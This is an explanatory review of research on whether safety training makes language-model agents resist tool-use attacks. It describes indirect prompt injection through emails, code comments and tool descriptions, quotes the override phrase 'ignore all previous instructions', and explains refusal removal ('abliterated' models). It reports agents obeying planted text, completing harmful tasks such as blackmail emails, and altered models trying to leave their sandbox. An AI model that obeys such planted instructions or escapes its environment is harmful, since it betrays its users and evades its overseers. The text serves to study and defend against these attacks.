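# Do safety-aligned language models resist tool-use attacks better than their pretrained versions?

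## Backbone models, post-training and the attacks on tool-using agents

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model takes actions as well as writing text. The model reads a user's request and writes either a reply or a tool call, which is structured output that ordinary software executes, for example by sending an email or running code. This language model is the agent's backbone model. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes a plain language model from an agent, which adds tools, memory and other modules.

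Developers make a backbone model in two broad phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Post-training is everything that comes afterwards. It includes instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, and safety training, which teaches it to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour. It often includes tool-use training too. An aligned model has had both instruction tuning and safety training. Whether it resists tool-use attacks better than its pretrained version depends on what each training step changes and on the kind of attack.

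### From text predictor to tool user

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient case because its developers released the data and the model from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage. The example here is Instruct, the 7-billion-parameter version tuned for chat and tool use.

Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), drawn largely from crawled web text and academic PDFs. A model at this point continues whatever text it receives, and the pretraining objective does not reward declining a request. Given a question, the model may write an answer or more questions, since documents of both kinds exist.

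Next came a shorter stage called midtraining, which used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning, which in a trial run raised the average score on their own test suite from 48.8 to 50.7. A further stage for long documents produced Olmo 3 Base. Even this pretrained model was therefore trained on many requests followed by answers, but not on the chat format, which uses special markers to separate a user's turn from the model's. The team removed those markers from the midtraining data after a trial in which the model scattered them through its output. Its score on a school mathematics test fell from 49.43 to 0 in that trial because the scoring software could no longer find the answers.

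Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The SFT data for Instruct comprise 2,152,112 prompts on chat, mathematics, code, science and other subjects. About 110,000 of them (5%) come from safety datasets, and 227,579 (11%) are examples of tool use. Most of the tool-use examples are simulated conversations in which another language model generated the user's messages, the tool results and the assistant's replies, covering about 42,600 functions. A smaller number are records of agents searching the web or the scientific literature through real servers. In some of the simulated examples the assistant refuses, but it does so because it lacks a tool or a piece of information, not because the request is harmful.

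Two more stages came after SFT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model pairs of responses and adjusts its parameters to favour the better one in each pair. The guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) contrasts this with the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences. About a tenth of Olmo 3's DPO prompts concern safety, and none come from the tool-use set. Finally, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model generated answers in chat, mathematics and code, and training made the high-scoring ones more probable.

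Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the models' outputs at each stage. They gave the models 436 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, both public collections, and had another language model judge whether each answer gave substantive help. These were chat prompts, with no tools involved.

| Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
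|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Almost all of the improvement came with SFT, and the later stages reversed a little of it. The top row is harder to interpret because Latif and colleagues gave the pretrained model raw text to complete and the others a chat format, so the presentation changed along with the training. An answer also counts as safe if it contains nothing useful to a wrongdoer, so a pretrained model that rambles will score well without refusing anything.

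Not all post-training produces the drop. The Olmo team also made versions that went straight from the pretrained model to reinforcement learning, skipping SFT and DPO. On SORRY-Bench, the version trained this way on a general mix gave unsafe answers 55.7% of the time, more often than the pretrained model, while the version trained on precise instruction following did so 10.3% of the time. These versions differ in data and objective, so the results do not establish a cause, but they do show that a post-trained model is not necessarily safety-trained.

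This recipe makes it hard to isolate the effect of safety training, because it introduces safety examples and tool-use examples in the same stage. The Instruct model's SFT also starts from a sibling that had already been through SFT on reasoning, so the step from the first row of the table to the second is larger than it looks. Other developers add tool use later. Functionary-Small-v3.2, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested in *AgentAlign*, was made by fine-tuning Meta's finished Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for tools. Releases that allow this kind of tracing are still uncommon, but the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another, with saved models from pretraining through to RL.

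### How an agent acts

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find their landlord's message about the rent and put the payment date in their calendar. The agent software combines the request with a description of each available tool, including its name, what it does and what inputs it needs, into a single text. The backbone model reads this text and writes a tool call to search the mailbox. In Olmo 3's format, the call is a line of Python-like code between special markers. The software detects the markers, runs the search and adds the landlord's email to the text. The model then reads the whole text again, including the email, and writes a second tool call to create the calendar entry. Once the software reports success, the model writes an ordinary reply to the user and the loop ends.

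Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) ran their agents this way in *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, using a simple loop that feeds each tool result back to the model. Commercial agents add more machinery, but the backbone model still receives only text, and the request, the tool descriptions and the email all reach it through one channel. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo*, a simulated office, bank and travel agency for testing agents, that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Markers can label the email as coming from outside, but whether the model treats it accordingly depends on what it learned in training.

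### Three attacks on the same assistant

In a **harmful request** attack, the user is the attacker. Instead of asking about the rent, the user asks the assistant to write to other tenants in the landlord's name and persuade them to pay into the wrong account. A resistant model refuses, preferably before it makes any tool call. Andriushchenko and colleagues built 110 basic tasks of this type, each needing two to eight different tools, in 11 categories including fraud and terrorism. Of the three attacks, this is the closest to what ordinary safety training covers, because the harm is visible in the request.

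In **indirect prompt injection**, the user is honest and the attacker is a third party. For example, the attacker might send the user an email containing text that tells the assistant to forward private messages to an outside address. NIST, the US standards agency, calls attacks of this type "agent hijacking" when they cause an agent to take harmful actions. A resistant model treats the email as information, ignores the planted text and finishes the calendar entry the user asked for. Refusing the whole task would also stop the attacker, but it would let anyone who can email the user block the assistant's work.

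An injected instruction may look harmless. The attacker's goals in *AgentDojo* include sending a colleague a link and booking the most expensive hotel in Paris, and a user might legitimately ask for either. They are attacks only because the request comes from someone other than the user. Learning to recognise dangerous content therefore does little to help a model resist them, and learning to follow instructions willingly might make it more vulnerable. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on agents built from 19 models, reports that agents rarely refuse injected instructions explicitly.

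**Tool-description attack.** *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an attacker can release a tool on an open platform and write its name and description so that agents pick it over honest alternatives. For example, an assistant might choose a calendar tool that secretly copies every entry to the attacker. The user's request is harmless, and the description may contain no instruction that the model should refuse. A resistant model chooses another tool, but this is difficult when its only evidence is two descriptions, one of them false. Part of the weakness may also lie outside the backbone model, because many agents use a separate search component, the retriever, to shortlist tools before the model sees them.

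*When the Manual Lies* (2026) studies a similar-sounding attack, in which tool descriptions contain hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for task requirements. The attacker is giving orders rather than advertising, so this is prompt injection by an unusual route. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with identical text placed either in a tool's output or in its description. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 54.9% of cases when the text was in the output and 6.8% when it was in the description. For Gemini-3-Flash, the rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6% when the text moved from the output to the description. Changing the placement reversed the ranking in 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models. A single figure for how well a model resists attack therefore means little unless it specifies the route.

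### Counting successes and failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. If *y* is 1 for an attempt that succeeds and 0 for one that fails, then over *N* attempts

attack success rate = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

Debenedetti and colleagues pair 97 ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and score each one by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. They avoid using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

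For harmful requests, *AgentHarm* gives each run a harm score between 0 and 1, with partial credit for partly completed tasks, and separately records the refusal rate, which is the share of tasks the agent declines. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a run counts as refused if a refusal appears at any point, even after several tool calls. A run in which the agent sends a fraudulent email and then refuses to continue therefore counts as refused but can still have a harm score above 0.

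Neither number means much without benign task success, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. This measure shows how much a defence reduces performance on ordinary tasks, and helps distinguish resistance from incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested this was because weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection has worked. Zhang and colleagues' results on harmful requests show resistance and incompetence mixed together. Ministral-8B-Instruct refused none of the harmful tasks and scored 67.4% on them, against 69.1% on harmless counterparts. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct refused 21.6% of the harmful tasks and scored only 41.9% on them. But it scored only 53.4% on the harmless ones, where it refused nothing, so some of its apparent safety is due to incompetence.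 The problem is likely to be worse for a pretrained model, which may never produce a tool call that the software can run.

### Which models a comparison compares

Papers in this literature use "base model" in different senses. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, uses the term strictly and excludes instruction-tuned derivatives. Elsewhere it often means whatever model the researchers started from, which is usually an instruction-tuned one. Latif and colleagues use it both ways. Their "Base" is the pretrained Olmo 3, but their "base instruction-tuned model" is a version of Qwen that has already been through post-training. A reader who misses the difference can mistake a comparison of two instruction-tuned models for evidence about pretraining. From here on, "pretrained model" has only the strict sense, and "base model" does not refer to an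 instruction-tuned one. "Pretrained" also excludes "uncensored" models, which are aligned models that someone has altered so that they seldom refuse.

Whether safety alignment helps can then mean two things. The first is whether an aligned model resists attack better than the pretrained model it came from. Few researchers have made this comparison under tool-use attack, and it changes instruction following, chat format, skill with tools and safety training all at once. The second is whether more safety training helps a model that already follows instructions. For example, *RAISED* (2026) proposes a training defence against prompt injection, and its undefended starting points, labelled "Vanilla", include Google's Gemma-4-12B-it, an instruction-tuned model that can already call tools. This second comparison comes much closer to isolating the safety training, but it includes no pretrained model,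 so a good result doesn't answer the first question. The two answers could differ if instruction tuning made a model more obedient to planted text and extra training against injections then helped. It is also disputed which of these models a risk evaluation should test.

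## Pretrained models compared directly with their post-trained versions

In at least three studies, researchers attacked pretrained models and their post-trained versions with planted or overriding instructions. Post-training lowered the attack success rate sharply in one study, lowered it slightly in another, and raised it in the third. Only the third study counted tool calls. None of the studies tested harmful requests from an agent's own user, and none separated the effect of safety training from that of the rest of post-training.

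### A chat assistant told to stay on topic

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a sharp fall in compliance with attacks between Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, and its post-trained version, Qwen3-4B. Both received the same prompts in the same format. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) cast the model as a customer service agent for a fictional company and told it to decline unrelated questions. The 300 attack prompts tried to break that role, for example by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. The pretrained model complied with 65% of them and the post-trained model with 28%.

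The team also looked inside the models for the source of this difference. Qwen3-4B processes text through 36 layers, and after each layer its state at a given token is a list of 2,560 numbers. The team trained a probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the input contains an attack. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probe scored 1.00 at the first layer in both models. Wen and colleagues conclude that pretraining builds the internal representation of an attack, and that post-training then suppresses compliance.

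The perfect score overstates the support for the first half of that conclusion. The harmless prompts were 60 ordinary questions, which would rarely contain phrases like "ignore all previous instructions". When the team used harmless questions written with attack-like vocabulary, a first-layer detector on the post-trained model scored 0.888. It caught only 13.3% of attacks spelled with digits in place of letters. The team also says that early layers mostly capture surface features of the text. They report these harder tests only for the post-trained model, so the pretrained model's 1.00 may reflect little more than the presence of certain words.

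To find where the model's state controls its behaviour, the team used activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on many attacks and average its internal state, at the last token of the prompt, over the runs in which it resisted.
2. Take a run in which it complied, pause the calculation at one layer, and overwrite the state there with that average.
3. Let the model continue writing, and record whether it now resists.

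In Qwen3-4B, patching any of the first 18 layers changed little, but patching layer 24 turned about 90% of complying runs into resisting ones. Random changes of the same size had a much smaller effect, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result. On prompts that the model sometimes resisted and sometimes obeyed, patching in the average from resisting runs raised resistance from 57% to 93%, while a random change lowered it to 15%.

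Wen and colleagues patched only instruction-tuned models. For the pretrained model, they measured the distance between its average complying and resisting states at a late layer. This distance was 72.5, compared with 126.0 after post-training. The increase fits their view that post-training sharpens an existing distinction, but it does not show what controls the pretrained model's behaviour.

The drop from 65% to 28% may also be weak evidence about agents. It comes from one pair of models, and resisting in this test means obeying the developer's instruction to stay on topic. Instruction tuning teaches that kind of obedience, so the improvement need not come from safety training. The wording of attacks mattered at least as much as the training stage. The same post-trained model complied with 25% of injections hidden in simulated search results and, in a small pilot, 73% of injections presented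 as support tickets.

Wen and colleagues ran agent tests only on post-trained models, mainly Mistral-7B. It carried out the attacker's action in 36 of 62 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of poisoned tool results, and in 10 of 24 from AgentDojo. A probe again detected the injected text perfectly from the first layer, but patching a single token never flipped more cases than a random change did. In one InjecAgent comparison, patching flipped 28% of cases and the random change flipped 31%. Wen and colleagues suggest that an agent's decision is spread over several generated steps. If so, the control point they found in the chat setting does not carry over to agents.

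### Planted comments in code

An attacker can also hide an instruction in a code comment and wait for a developer to paste it into a project. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, gave ten open models 700 unfinished pieces of web code. Each contained a comment asking for something insecure, such as running whatever system command a visitor supplies. Automated checkers then looked for security weaknesses in the completed code. Three of the pretrained models had a post-trained version in the set:

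| Model | Vulnerable code, pretrained | Vulnerable code, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 3B | 92.3% | 84.1% |

On ordinary coding tasks, the ten models produced vulnerable code 1.7% to 5.1% of the time, though those tasks also offered fewer chances to do so. The pretrained models therefore already acted on planted instructions, and post-training reduced this only slightly. Pretrained models also complete code well, so a lack of skill probably does not explain why the difference between the two versions is small.

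The test's main weakness is that the user's own prompt told the model to complete every part of the code marked by such a comment. Ignoring the comment would have meant disobeying the user, so the test does not show whether post-training helps a model tell the user's instructions from someone else's. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this distinction. Their models were also mid-sized and had only light safety training, and the test measured insecure code rather than tool calls.

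### Injected tool calls

The comparison closest to a real agent is a side experiment in *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies a defence that shows untrusted text to the model as a picture. In the experiment, a user asks the model to summarise a document and answer three questions about it. The document contains a planted instruction to call an unrelated tool, for example to transfer money or retrieve a password. The attack succeeds if the model writes an executable call to that tool, even if details such as the amount are wrong. The paper calls this direct injection because the user supplies the document, but it is indirect prompt injection as defined earlier, because the planted text represents text from a third party.

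| Model | Attack success, pretrained | Attack success, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Attacks succeeded more often after post-training in all four pairs. Zhang and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model to act on written commands, and that the model then also acts on commands in a document. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, they fine-tuned three models on 12,379 harmless instructions presented as pictures, with no attacks in the data. Attacks delivered as pictures then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. They note that they did not do a matching run with text-only instructions, which would show whether the change was specific to pictures.

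This result seems to contradict the Qwen3-4B study, but the two tests measure different behaviour. The customer service agent resists attacks by following its developer's explicit instruction to decline other topics. The document reader has no such instruction, and it can call the attacker's tool and still answer the user's questions correctly. Better instruction following would therefore help the customer service agent resist attacks but make the document reader more vulnerable to them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running the same pair of models through both set-ups.

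Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/42, which suggests about 42 cases per figure. If so, the difference for InternVL3.5-38B is three cases. Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison as correlational because everything in each developer's post-training changed at once. They also developed the benchmark's attack wording by keeping what most reliably produced tool calls in trials, and all ten models in their main evaluation are post-trained. Wording developed against pretrained models might have narrowed the gap. A larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the pretrained models can write a working tool call at all.

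### Why raw success rates mislead

For an attack to succeed through a tool, the model must go along with the attacker and also write a call that the software can run. The attack success rate combines the two:

attack success = P(valid tool call) × P(compliance given a valid call)

In a hypothetical example, a pretrained model writes a valid call 20% of the time and complies with the attacker in 80% of those cases, so its attack success rate is 0.20 × 0.80 = 16%. An aligned model writes a valid call 95% of the time and complies in 30% of those cases, so its rate is 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5%. The aligned model has the higher attack success rate because it writes valid calls far more often, even though it complies with the attacker in a much smaller share of them.

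The raw rate is the relevant number for choosing between these two models for an agent today, because a call that fails to run does no harm. The second factor is needed to determine how alignment changed the model's tendency to obey an attacker. It also indicates what would happen if a developer fixed the pretrained model's formatting, for example with software that forces its output into a valid call.

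Zhang and colleagues' figures can't be separated into the rate of valid calls and compliance, but the formula limits how they can be interpreted. Post-trained Qwen3.5-9B called the attacker's tool 69.0% of the time, so its compliance was at least 69.0%. The pretrained version called it 2.4% of the time, so it could have been equally compliant only if it wrote valid calls at most 3.5% of the time (2.4 / 69.0). That would be a very low rate for a model of this size, so at least part of the rise is probably a real increase in compliance. For InternVL3.5-1B, the same calculation gives 16%, and a small pretrained model could easily write valid calls less often than that.

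In the InternVL3.5-38B pair, by contrast, the pretrained version called the attacker's tool half the time, so it can write valid calls. If it could do so 70% of the time, its compliance would be 50 / 70 = 71%. If nearly all the post-trained version's calls were valid, its compliance would be about 57%. Post-training would then have made the model less compliant, even though it called the attacker's tool more often.

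A proper test would measure a model's skill with tools on harmless tasks that need the same tools as the attack. The attacked runs can't measure this skill because the user's request needs no tool, so almost any tool call is already a sign that the model complied with the attack. Even with a separate test, dividing the attack success rate by the success rate on harmless tasks assumes that the model is equally skilled with tools in both settings.

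### Models fine-tuned for a single task

If instruction tuning makes models obey planted text, one defence is to skip that tuning. Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Jatmo* with models that each do one job, such as summarising reviews. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, produce outputs for up to 400 inputs. They then fine-tuned davinci-002, a pretrained model in the strict sense, on the input-output pairs without the instruction. The resulting model is neither strictly pretrained nor aligned, because it has had post-training on one task but no general instruction tuning.

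Across seven tasks, the best injections succeeded against these models less than 0.5% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The quality of their ordinary output stayed within 2% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. But the comparison favoured the single-task models, because GPT-3.5-Turbo had no fine-tuning for the task and received its instruction and the untrusted data together in one prompt. The team had also picked ten of the 13 attacks for each task because they worked well on GPT-3.5-Turbo. Piet and colleagues expected that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model in the same way would not protect it, but didn't test this.

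Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, came closer to making this comparison. They fine-tuned three pretrained models and GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same 1,500 summaries of beauty-product reviews. They then attacked each model with 144 prompts, half with an instruction to add the word "pwned" to the summary and half with an instruction to reveal the date. They measured summary quality with ROUGE-L, which scores overlap with reference summaries from 0 to 1.

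| Model before fine-tuning | Attack success | Summary quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B, pretrained | 9.7% | 0.29 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, pretrained | 11.1% | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5-4B, pretrained | 25.0% | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, instruction-tuned | 100% | 0.88 |

Fine-tuning on one task evidently did not protect GPT-3.5-Turbo. The models fine-tuned from pretrained versions did much better, though they were not immune. The reason is hard to identify because GPT-3.5-Turbo also came from a different developer and was, by the paper's figures, at least 25 times larger than the others. It was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, while the others were fine-tuned with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small number of added parameters. In every case, better summaries also went with more successful attacks, so some of the apparent resistance may come from being worse at the task. The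 quality scores exaggerate that pattern somewhat, because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries.

Neither study fine-tunes the pretrained and chat versions of LLaMA 2-7B on the same summaries, which would be a cleaner test. The results also don't transfer easily to agents, because these models call no tools and each performs a single task.

The protection may also be weaker with newer pretrained models. Suri and McCrae found that their single-task models still tended to obey words like "append" and "ignore", and they attribute this to tutorials and similar pages in the pretraining data. Munir and colleagues' pretrained models readily followed planted comments. Olmo 3's developers deliberately include instruction data before post-training begins, so a pretrained model like Olmo 3's may have learned to follow instructions more thoroughly than davinci-002 did.

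### Tests after each training stage

The best way to separate these effects would be to attack the same model after every training stage, which Olmo 3's saved checkpoints make possible. No one appears to have published such a test with tool-use attacks for Olmo 3 or for Tülu 3, another open post-training recipe.

The existing stage-by-stage studies measure things other than resistance to tool-use attacks. The SORRY-Bench results described earlier, for example, come from harmful chat requests. Latif and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 Think, a version trained to reason at length before answering. It gave unsafe answers 8.9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 7.6% after reinforcement learning, compared with 3.9% for the finished Instruct model. Two post-training recipes can therefore produce different levels of safety from the same pretrained model, which is another reason not to generalise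 from a single pair of pretrained and post-trained models.

Ettinger and colleagues evaluated Olmo 3 on additional safety benchmarks covering toxic language, harmful requests, hazardous knowledge and social bias, but none of these benchmarks includes attacks through tools. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) follows Olmo 3 Think through 16 checkpoints on 76 tasks designed to reveal behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The first checkpoint comes after supervised fine-tuning, so the study doesn't include the pretrained model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) does include the pretrained model among its 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, but it studies how varied the outputs are.

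No published attack study seems to have taught a pretrained model a tool format by example, either. Pretrained models tend to continue patterns, so including several worked tool calls in the prompt should raise the share of valid calls without further training. An experimenter could measure that share on harmless tasks, plant an injection in the next tool result, and repeat the procedure at each later checkpoint with the same examples. The experiment would need a control for the effect of the examples, because showing an assistant promptly acting on whatever it reads could itself encourage compliance. Researchers more often compare an aligned model with a version whose refusal behavior has been removed. This avoids much of the formatting problem because both models have learned to use the chat format and tools, but it leaves out the pretrained model.

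## Aligned models compared with versions whose refusals were removed

Refusal removal means editing an aligned model's parameters or training it further so that it seldom declines a request. People publish the altered models on open platforms, usually labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) counted 771 models labelled "abliterated" on Hugging Face.

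A model whose refusals were removed can run in the same agent as its aligned original, but it is a poor substitute for a pretrained model because it keeps its instruction tuning. That part of post-training seems most likely to make a model follow planted instructions. Removing refusals can also damage unrelated skills or leave some safety training in place. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) found that a family of uncensored models called Dolphin keeps a trace of safety training in its internal states. Amplifying that trace made one of the models fully safe again on the paper's test of harmful requests.

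This comparison can show how much refusing contributes to resisting attacks in a model that already follows instructions. It doesn't measure the full effect of safety training, which may also teach other forms of caution. None of the studies below tested a refusal-removed agent against an attacker's planted instructions or a misleading tool, so harmful requests are the only tool-use attack they cover, and some of the studies involve no attacker.

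### Harmful requests to agents

In the most direct test, Lermen and colleagues built a simple agent with web search, a browser, file access, and a simulated mailbox and cryptocurrency wallet. They gave it 28 harmful tasks, such as sending a blackmail email or bribing a senator, and 24 harmless ones. The agent ran on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, each tested with its refusals intact and with them removed.

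| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Harmful tasks completed (of 28) | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, aligned | 18 | 3 | 22 |
| 8B, refusal-removed | 26 | 0 | 19 |
| 70B, aligned | 18 | 7 | 21 |
| 70B, refusal-removed | 26 | 0 | 19 |

At both model sizes, removing refusals raised the completion rate on harmful tasks from 64% to 93%. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance even with so few tasks, since a paired test gives a p-value below 0.04 regardless of which tasks changed. Better tool use doesn't explain the rise either, because completion of the harmless tasks fell slightly. Safety training was therefore preventing some harm in these agents, although they still completed almost two thirds of the harmful tasks before refusals were removed.

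Recorded refusals account for only part of the change. The aligned 8B model refused three tasks and its altered version completed eight more, so at least five of the gains came on tasks that the aligned model had failed without a recorded refusal. Lermen and colleagues looked only at final outputs and may have missed refusals in the middle of a run. They also describe the 8B model in a caption as refusing most of the harmful tasks, which doesn't match the counts.

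Two features of the set-up affect the size of the gap. Every run, whether the model was aligned or altered, began with a system prompt telling the assistant that it was not bound by any rules. Aligned models might refuse more with an ordinary prompt, so the gap may understate the effect of removing refusals. Also, on some tasks, the only evidence of the agent's success was its own report.

A later study, *Behavior Beyond Text*, shows that this comparison depends heavily on whether the refusals were successfully removed. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five aligned models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, along with tools for carrying them out. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as requests for protected patient data. The team then tried to remove each model's refusals and repeated 200 of the prompts. They also measured refusals in ordinary chat to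 check whether the removal had worked.

| Model | Chat refusals, before and after | Unsafe tool calls, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | 12.0% → 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 32.5% → 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 45.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% → 94% | 46.0% → 23.5% |

The middle column explains why the results in the last column seem contradictory. The edit increased Qwen3's refusals, so the edited model can't usefully be treated as a version with refusals removed, and its drop in unsafe calls is unsurprising. Gemma 3 27B, which the table omits, produced nonsense after the edit and made no tool calls. Its unsafe calls fell from 13% to zero, which Gupta and colleagues rightly call a collapse in capability.

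Command R is the most informative case because its refusals fell furthest and its edit was the only one to pass the team's check for side effects on harmless prompts. Its unsafe tool calls rose by half, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 10 percentage points for the increase. Mistral's rise was smaller and could be due to chance.

After the edit, Llama refused less in chat but also made fewer unsafe calls, probably because the edit reduced its tool use generally. It called a tool on 74% of the harmful prompts before the edit and 56.5% afterwards, while the share of those calls that were unsafe hardly changed (61% before and 64% after). Pretrained models present the same difficulty, because a low attack success rate can reflect fewer working calls. Gupta and colleagues also scored the calls as written, without executing them.

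Chat tests may understate how much partly removing a model's refusals affects its behavior as an agent. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that refusal breaks down under a weaker intervention in tool calls than in chat.

### Authorised security work

Removing refusals might also affect how well an agent does legitimate work. Security staff often need an agent to find a flaw in their own software and show that it matters, and a model trained to refuse anything resembling hacking might get in the way. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, tested this with 30 authorised tasks in a closed environment. Each involved a small piece of code with a deliberate flaw. The agent had to do one of five things:

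- locate the flaw
- check whether the running program could reach it
- prove that it could be triggered
- confirm that a patch blocked it
- write a report on it

Automatic checks determined whether the agent succeeded. Four aligned models and their altered versions each attempted every task five times, and the larger Gemma model also ran under two more prompts, for 1,500 runs in total. David and Gervais also scored each run's evidence from 0 to 5, based on whether the agent read the right file and whether it named the file, the function, the type of flaw and the supporting detail.

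| Model pair | Success, aligned | Success, altered | Evidence score, aligned | Evidence score, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.80 | 0.21 |

These figures, including the 14.0% against 0.7%, measure how well an agent does a legitimate job. Nobody attacked the agents, so the figures are not attack success rates and don't show how well the agents resist attacks.

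The Gemma result is doubtful even as a measure of how much alignment reduces performance. The 31B runs contain no refusals, so the aligned model's worse results can't be explained by a refusal to do security work. When told that the work was authorised and defensive, the aligned model succeeded in none of its 150 runs. In one typical failure, it read the correct file, wrote a plausible report and blamed the wrong function. Overall, the altered version named the expected function or other code element about twice as often as the aligned model (81% against 41%).

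The gap also appeared on tasks unrelated to security. David and Gervais gave each version 20 ordinary coding tasks, such as fixing a mistaken condition, for a total of 100 runs per version. The aligned Gemma models succeeded in none of their runs, while the altered 31B succeeded in 39 and the altered 26B in 41. David and Gervais had said they would attribute a security gap to safety alignment only if ordinary coding showed no comparable gap, so they drop that interpretation.

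It is strange for a 31-billion-parameter model to score zero in 100 ordinary coding runs and do worse on the security tasks than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Something in the set-up probably lowered the aligned model's scores. Under the first version of the agent software, it failed all 50 of its trial runs by repeatedly listing files or writing malformed tool calls, while the altered version failed that way once. After the team made the software more forgiving, those failures stopped, but the aligned model still completed none of the same tasks. The two versions of the 26B model also came from different publishers, who had each compressed it to run on local hardware. David and Gervais acknowledge that compression, chat templates and extra training could all differ within a pair.

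A second study of the same official Gemma model makes it less likely that one faulty set-up explains all the results. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with a different altered version on defensive code analysis, without an agent loop. When the models wrote patches for flawed Java programs, 32.8% of the altered model's patches compiled, against 9.0% of the aligned model's. Much of this gap arose before compilation, because only 29.9% of the aligned model's patches were usable at all, compared with 67.8% of the altered model's. Yet the aligned model was often better at detecting and classifying flaws when the prompt used neutral wording, though its advantage could shrink or reverse when the prompt used security terms. This sensitivity to wording would be expected if safety training made the model hesitant about security work, but such hesitancy can't explain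 the gap on ordinary coding.

Li and colleagues also tested a Qwen pair, in which the altered model found the vulnerable line on its first guess 6.95% of the time, compared with 4.10% for the aligned model. In the agent study, the altered Qwen succeeded three times and its original eight times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing refusals does not appear to have a consistent effect on this kind of work.

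The altered Llama, by contrast, failed through bad tool use in 124 of its 150 security runs, compared with 35 for the aligned version. Under attack, it would probably look very resistant, because it can rarely complete any action, including the attacker's.

David and Gervais also measured safety by recording unsafe actions, such as trying to leave the closed environment or reach an outside system. The altered 26B Gemma took such actions in 5.3% of its security runs, and the aligned version took them in none. The altered Llama did so in 3.3% of runs, and the altered 31B Gemma and Qwen never did. This suggests that some altered models are more likely to act unsafely even on legitimate work, but only eight Gemma runs and five Llama runs included unsafe actions. An altered model that gets further into a task also has more chances to act unsafely.

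### Documents that suggest wrongdoing

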